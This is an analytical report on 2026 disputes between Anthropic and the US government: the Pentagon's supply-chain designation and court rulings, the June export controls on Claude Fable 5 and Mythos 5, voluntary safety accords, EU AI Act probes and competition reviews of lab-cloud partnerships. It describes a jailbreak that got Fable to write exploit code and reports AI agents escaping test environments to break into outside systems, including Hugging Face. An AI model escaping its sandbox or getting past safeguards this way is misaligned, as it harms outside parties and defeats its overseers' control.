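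Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do any of these things. The government first argued that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. By the summer it had largely dropped this argument, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the military's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

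The 2018 law has a similar list but ends with "or otherwise manipulate". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in a broad dictionary sense that applies regardless of motive. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, since it couldn't be sure Claude would do what the department needed.

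Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes her at length. She accepted that "manipulate" can have the majority's meaning, as when someone manipulates a doorknob by turning it. But she thought the court should read the word in light of the words around it. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she preferred Anthropic's definition, which was deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow, so under that definition the law didn't apply to it.

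Henderson's argument seems stronger. Under the majority's reading, a drone maker whose software refuses to fly near airports could be manipulating its product, and the department could exclude the maker if it considered the risk significant. Almost every supplier limits its product in some way. Even if Congress wanted to give the Secretary that much discretion, the last words of a list about saboteurs would be an odd place to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind weigh against the dictionary reading.

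The courts also described the same events differently. Lin discusses one case in which Claude refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in the military operation while talking to a software supplier, but the government's records don't include the executive's reasons. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

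Both courts were partly right about the technology. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them nor see what the military asked Claude to do. But training affects what a model will refuse, and Anthropic trains the model before delivering it. The government eventually relied on this, arguing that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgments into a model in advance. OpenAI or Google could do the same, so the government needed a reason to trust Anthropic less than its rivals. The reasons the department gave made the case about free speech.

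### Was it punishment for speaking?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Lin and Katsas agreed that it protects Anthropic's public statements about AI safety and that the government's measures harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government took those measures because of the statements.

In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Katsas therefore saw the conflict as a dispute over a contract term, accompanied by some rude language about "virtue-signaling".

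Lin relied more on what officials had written. Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's whole explanation for the measures before her. He gave Anthropic's insistence on its terms as one reason, but also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. The two bans had been in place for two years, but Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public.

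The evidence points to mixed motives, so the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show only that speech was a substantial reason, and then asked the government to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. She found that the government hadn't proved this.

On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If agreeing on a contract could still have settled the dispute, the contract mattered more than Lin allowed. The email also makes the security argument hard to take seriously, because the department was unlikely to sign a contract with a company it believed might sabotage its weapons.

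The courts also disagreed on procedure. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it, while the D.C. Circuit found the chance it got afterwards sufficient.

The two rulings may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.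 Her August ruling could therefore be challenged too.

### The military's case and the company's

An army has to know before a battle that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that even a supplier that isn't hostile creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Michael told the courts that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for a software company to answer a call.

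Another argument for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in war, but they can't remove Amodei. Katsas acknowledged that an unconstrained model might invent targets, just as an over-constrained one might shut down during an operation. He thought the President and the Secretary had to weigh these dangers, and a company's executives have no obvious claim to do it instead.

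Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The two bans could still restrict the department, depending on who decides what they mean. If software picked out 50 targets and an officer approved them all in a minute, Anthropic might call this autonomous warfare, while the department would say that a human was involved.

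Anthropic's best argument starts with the fact that nobody had to buy Claude. The company knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. Anthropic told the department what the limits were and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In a brief that the Society for the Rule of Law quotes, former national security officials accept that the government may prefer a different product, but they object to it punishing a company for its beliefs about the dangers of its own technology.

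These positions conflict less than the language on both sides suggests. The military can refuse to buy from suppliers that set conditions, and Anthropic can keep its conditions and lose the contract. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. The real dispute is over the government's next step, when it went beyond choosing its own suppliers and told others whom they could deal with.

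The government has almost no case for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Nothing in section 3252 allows it, and forbidding a shipbuilder to use Claude in its payroll office doesn't make any weapon safer. The narrower exclusion is easier to defend as policy. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed it. But the Pentagon could probably have written a ban on Claude into its contracts with them. The Justice Department noted in San Francisco that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude without relying on section 3252. That would have given much the same protection without officially describing an American company as a security risk.

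### Rivals and partners

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Hegseth's January rule covered every AI contract, so OpenAI had presumably agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with a safety layer added that made no exceptions to that clause. The same rule applies to new contracts with Google and xAI.

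Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had ever raised such concerns. He had a reason to say so in a negotiation, but rival models did exist, which made Anthropic much easier to punish. If Claude had been the only model that could do the work, he would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or compel the company to supply it.

A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the government. The filers were unusually varied, from retired military officers to the American Civil Liberties Union, though the number of briefs doesn't show which side is right on the law. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have since urged the full court to rehear the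 case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power and sell Claude to their own customers, and with Oracle they share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power, along with the cloud marketplaces that brought in nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026. This threatened Anthropic far more than losing the military as a customer.

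The companies didn't have to choose between Anthropic and their military business. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military, and Lin suspended the order within four weeks. In April Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, and Amazon's current computing contract with Anthropic began in May. Neither would have gone ahead if it had expected to lose its military business as a result.

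Trade associations also spoke for big tech. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed with three similar groups, supported Anthropic. One of those groups, CCIA, later criticised the D.C. Circuit for leaving contractors less certain of what counts as a risk, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Through these associations, a company that sells to the Pentagon can object to the Pentagon's policy without signing its own name.

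### What it cost Anthropic

Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The potential loss of business from other customers was much larger. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

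Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. By September it was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This claim is hard to check. The original forecast assumed that all the measures would stand, but Lin suspended three of the four within a month, and Anthropic also had a legal interest in giving a high figure.

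Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, despite this dispute and the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on its models in June. Sales might have grown even faster without the exclusion. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity for much of the year and had to rent more at high prices. When a contractor left, Anthropic could probably use the same chips to serve another customer, which would make its loss smaller than the value of the cancelled contracts. The exclusion would do more harm in a year when demand was weak.

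Some of the damage may come later. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and said that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A bank choosing a model for the next five years could be put off by the fear of another dispute between the company and the government, even if it doesn't think Anthropic is dangerous.

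The government remained interested in Anthropic's models while the exclusion was in force. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, was already deploying the model.

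## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic only from military work, but in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department made two of the company's models unavailable to all customers worldwide for more than two weeks.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept anyone with an account from using those abilities.

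### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

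Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Checking passports wouldn't have settled it, because the export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens. So the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put Fable's reach at hundreds of millions of people. The damage was smaller than that number suggests, because Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days.

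### The jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave China's hackers nothing they couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

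Anthropic sets its safeguards to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's method got only these probably harmless requests through. The company had an interest in saying so, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined the original and improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, it found them extraordinarily strong.

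The government's best defence is that it could not have known this on June 12. If one jailbreak worked, another might have given access to much more, and Fable was already in public use. That would justify a pause of a few days for testing. It doesn't explain why the order targeted foreigners, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic had to shut everyone out.

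In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

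If the report is right, Amazon influenced Anthropic's business in a way that neither its non-voting shares nor its contracts allowed. But Amazon had little reason to want this outcome, because it owned a large part of Anthropic and the order took a product off its own cloud.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He based the letter on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

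The first ground doesn't fit the order well, because the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign spies.

A more basic problem is that using Claude may not involve an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's computers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't have that power yet.

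Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing Claude to ordinary software, whose source code a patient engineer can partly reconstruct from the finished program. The rules still don't count showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more.

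An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, leaving a court little time to decide whether it was lawful. An order like this can therefore have most of its effect before a judge reviews it.

### June 26: a partial return and a second restricted model

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable remained unavailable.

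The model with the weaker safeguards therefore came back first. That order is understandable, because officials can check a list of 100 organisations but not hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said the organisations on the list operate and defend critical infrastructure, so they had good reason to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and that Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving them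 "customer by customer".

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and said it should not become the "long-term default". Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. It's hard to know how voluntary the delay was, since a competitor had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier.

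### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. According to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for these two models and future ones.

Anthropic said it will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities important to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will also provide staff and computing for joint research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It said it has trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also mistakenly blocks ordinary coding requests more often, so the settlement made the service somewhat worse for customers.

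Some of this was not new, as Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. But Lutnick has now reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments are still secret.

Lutnick publicly cited an updated assessment of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Cyber Security News (2026), but this did not explain the change of mind either. The main change outsiders could see was a filter against one trick, and that trick exposed abilities that rival models already had. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. On June 30 Anthropic was "coordinating" with the government about their access, although it no longer needed a licence.

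### Rules that nobody has to follow

The government now has several arrangements with the labs, but no law that requires its approval before a release.

| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | Main content | Force | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump's executive order | government may see models up to 30 days before release | voluntary | yes |
| June 30 | Anthropic's commitments | testing, reporting and work on future releases | Commerce may reimpose controls | in part |
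| August 4 | review framework | security review before release | voluntary | no |
| September 29 | accord with six companies | internal controls, outside auditors, board reviews | "morally binding" | yes |

The June 2 order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them.

The August framework carried out that order. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, but the public can't see which models it covers or what would trigger a review, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that it applies only to closed models, which leaves out open-weight models, and no government can recall those once they are downloaded. The reason for the exemption may be practical, since the government can hardly review Chinese developers' models before release,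 but it also gives American developers a small reason to publish their weights.

The September meeting came after AI agents escaped from the labs' test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Trump signed the accord with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for SpaceX, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The companies promised controls on how their models behave, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some were already doing parts of this. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap in place of legislation that Trump opposes.

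The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Even if the companies meet every deadline, the accord gives him no power to stop a model, and the June letter is still the only precedent for the government doing so.

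### Why a model is easier to cut off than a chip

A control on chips works slowly because a buyer like the UAE keeps the chips it already has. Users of a closed model have no copy to keep, since every answer comes from computers that the developer or its cloud partners control.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Berlin time. If a software company in Berlin had built Fable into its product, the product would have stopped working or fallen back on an older model by about 1 a.m. The control applied whether the company bought Fable from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company's own customers might not have known they were using Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to search their internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms for hidden connections to the two models.

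Chip controls can also treat countries differently, as the approvals for the Gulf did, but the June order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and under the order's wording it would have needed a licence to continue.

Allied governments had no quick way to respond. Five days into the suspension, Trump and Lutnick discussed global AI standards with other leaders and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) describes the effort as US-led, so the allies were discussing rules with the government that had just cut off their access. Common standards might make another sudden order less likely, but they would not give a European government its own model.

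Foreign customers can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready. To protect them from US government restrictions, the backup would need to be a non-American supplier or an open-weight model on their own computers. For many uses, that means a weaker model. Some Americans also worry about customers leaving. In August, Senate Democrats blamed the administration's unclear rules for pushing American companies elsewhere, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Cheap Chinese models are one obvious alternative.

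### Europe's slower route

The European Union has more formal power over the labs than any other foreign authority. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

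Anthropic's sales will come to about $50 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter only matches the third. The largest possible fine would then be about $1.5 billion, which would be unpleasant but would not threaten the company's survival. Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing every two weeks in the third quarter.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents also got into outside systems during the summer. By October the European Commission's AI Office was investigating both companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could open its first formal proceedings under the AI Act in December, though the decision may slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On December 6 it was still assessing the companies'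 replies to its questions, according to the title of Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Commission may not win. Some lawyers think the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests rather than while serving customers. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably also argue that its break-in happened a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the Act's obligations had already applied for nearly a year.

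Five months from the incident to a possible opening of proceedings seems slow compared with 90 minutes, but companies under the AI Act know which rules they may have broken and the maximum penalty, and they can respond before they pay it. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

Restricting sales would hurt European users first, although it sounds more serious than the fine. Brussels would be limiting European companies' access to a model, as Washington did in June. It might do so over a truly dangerous model, but it is unlikely to do so over a late or incomplete answer to a questionnaire.

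### Who has the last word?

Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order the same evening. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a model without being ordered to. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. These events suggest that the US government, at least, can stop a model release when it wants to.

The ban lasted only 18 days, which suggests the opposite. The government made its first exceptions for organisations that needed Mythos 5 to defend themselves. By September 29 Trump was promising never to stifle AI and praising the companies for policing themselves. The government needs the labs for cybersecurity, economic growth and its competition with China, so it can't keep their best models switched off for long.

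However, the quick reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials would also have backed down quickly if they had found out that the jailbreak was minor, whether or not they needed Anthropic. The terms of the settlement are more informative. Anthropic made promises about models it hadn't yet built, while the government gave up only an order it can issue again.

I therefore find the first reading more convincing for the United States, but the government's power over any one lab depends on the others being available, as it did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Customers could manage without Fable for a few weeks because in June they could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the government tried to withdraw the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, the loss would affect American companies and agencies immediately, and the government would face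 much more pressure to back down.

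## Competition authorities and the partnerships between labs and cloud firms

The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one letter, but competition authorities have spent years examining the labs' partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft without ordering any changes. Britain's competition regulator investigated Microsoft and OpenAI for 15 months, then decided it had no power to review the partnership.

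### Why merger review missed the partnerships

Merger control lets an authority examine a takeover and block it if it would harm competition. In the United States, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of certain large acquisitions before completing them. This duty mainly covers purchases of voting shares, purchases of assets, and purchases that give the buyer control. It generally doesn't cover non-voting shares, or loans that can convert into shares until the lender converts them into voting shares. A contract to buy computing isn't an acquisition, so the duty doesn't cover it.

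Amazon, Google and Microsoft built their partnerships almost entirely from these pieces. If Amazon had tried to buy Anthropic outright in 2023, it would have had to file for merger review and wait. Instead, it provided $4 billion through notes convertible into non-voting shares, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Separate agreements made Amazon Anthropic's main supplier of computing power and let Amazon sell Claude and use it in its own products. Amazon also had a right to early notice of any attempt to take control of Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. These terms gave Amazon much of what a buyer would want, including some protection against a rival buying Anthropic.

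This doesn't prove that the companies were trying to avoid review, since the labs wanted to stay independent and a minority stake costs less than a whole company. A deal that avoids the filing can still be illegal. American law forbids buying even part of a company's shares if this may substantially reduce competition. The authorities can sue after a deal closes, but they first have to learn what the contracts contain.

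### What the FTC found

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents and written answers from companies even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Because the agency has to protect trade secrets, the public version blacks out many names and numbers, and often reports only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term.

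Much of the money the cloud firms invested was due to return to them as sales. By the staff's tally from public reports, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud firm saw little risk in building for its partner, because if the partner defaulted, the firm could use the equipment's capacity itself or resell it.

The cloud firms also received a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to get special treatment. At least one lab effectively couldn't release a model through its own API until the model was on its partner's cloud, so a delay by the partner could also delay the lab's API sales.

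The findings about the cloud firms' access to their partners' information are the most worrying, because all three firms develop their own models. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The labs also benefited, getting technical help, large discounts on computing and a say in the design of new chips.

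The staff listed three possible harms. Cloud firms might keep scarce computing from labs other than their partners, spending commitments and specialised software might make leaving too expensive for a lab, and cloud firms might use what they learned to compete with the labs. There was some evidence for the first two. In 2023 one cloud firm wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but couldn't sign long contracts. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its software to Azure 17 months after its first deal with Microsoft.

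None of this established that competition had suffered, and the staff said that analyzing that question was beyond the scope of their study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report but told readers to skip the part on possible harms or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three deals couldn't support predictions about a whole industry. His criticism is fair, though a list of possible harms to watch for is still useful if nobody treats it as a finding that they have occurred. Ferguson also wanted the FTC to make sure that big tech did not control AI companies in order to weaken them as competitors.

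Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to look more closely at AI. But there is no sign of a government lawsuit against any of the three partnerships. Press reports since late 2024 have described a broader FTC investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses, though such investigations can last for years and end without a case.

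### Three British decisions

British law reaches further than the American filing rules, because the CMA can review a deal that gives a company only "material influence" over another's commercial policy. The two higher levels are the ability to control that policy and a controlling interest in the company. A move from one level to the next can also count as a merger. But the deal must also pass a size test, based on the target's British sales or the two companies' combined share of some product or service in Britain.

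| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA could not review it | Influence over the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | too small on both size tests | left undecided |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | no material influence, and British sales too small | not material |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | no increase from influence to control | high, since 2019 |

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small for the CMA to review under its merger rules. Anthropic's British sales did not exceed the threshold, then £70 million a year, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%. A fast-growing lab can be important before it meets such tests. If Britain provided 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $500 million in three months, several times the old annual threshold. Since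 January 2025 the CMA has had another test, aimed at very large buyers, that doesn't depend on the target's sales.

Google's partnership with Anthropic also fell below the CMA's sales threshold (The Independent, *Competition watchdog clears Google's partnership with Anthropic AI*), but this time the CMA did decide whether Google had material influence. Joel Bamford, its head of mergers, said Google had not gained the ability to materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy (Silicon Republic). Google did have a right to be consulted on significant business issues, under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of this right only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google.

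The Microsoft case shows a different weakness. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019. The CMA saw no reason to investigate then, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for reviewing that deal had long passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gone from material influence to actual control.

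The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft was an influential participant in his return rather than the driving force. OpenAI's old board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. But Microsoft did influence OpenAI's business decisions. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the project did not go ahead. The published decision leaves out much of the surrounding detail.

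OpenAI changed its account during the case. It first said that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used potential sources of leverage. By then OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. It may have had a reason to play down that dependence earlier.

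The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control, "particularly in light of recent developments" that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. The main development was Microsoft's move from being OpenAI's exclusive supplier to having a right of first refusal, which it had announced only six weeks earlier. A company can therefore avoid a merger review by reducing its influence during the review. That isn't necessarily bad, since the authority would have wanted roughly the same change. But the decision doesn't stop Microsoft from increasing its influence again, and the CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless.

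### Europe turns to the clouds themselves

The European Commission is trying to use the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which can apply without a merger. The DMA imposes ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. On June 25, 2026, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers (European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026)).

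Neither AWS nor Azure meets the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds, which The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) calls the unusual part of the Commission's move. Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough financially, so the services must fall short on the number of users. Someone who watches a film on a service hosted by AWS may never know that AWS exists. The Commission relied instead on the clouds' established customer base and the high cost of leaving them, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under Digital Markets* (2026). It also considered the importance of AI tools and partnerships in keeping customers, according to TechRadar's *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?*

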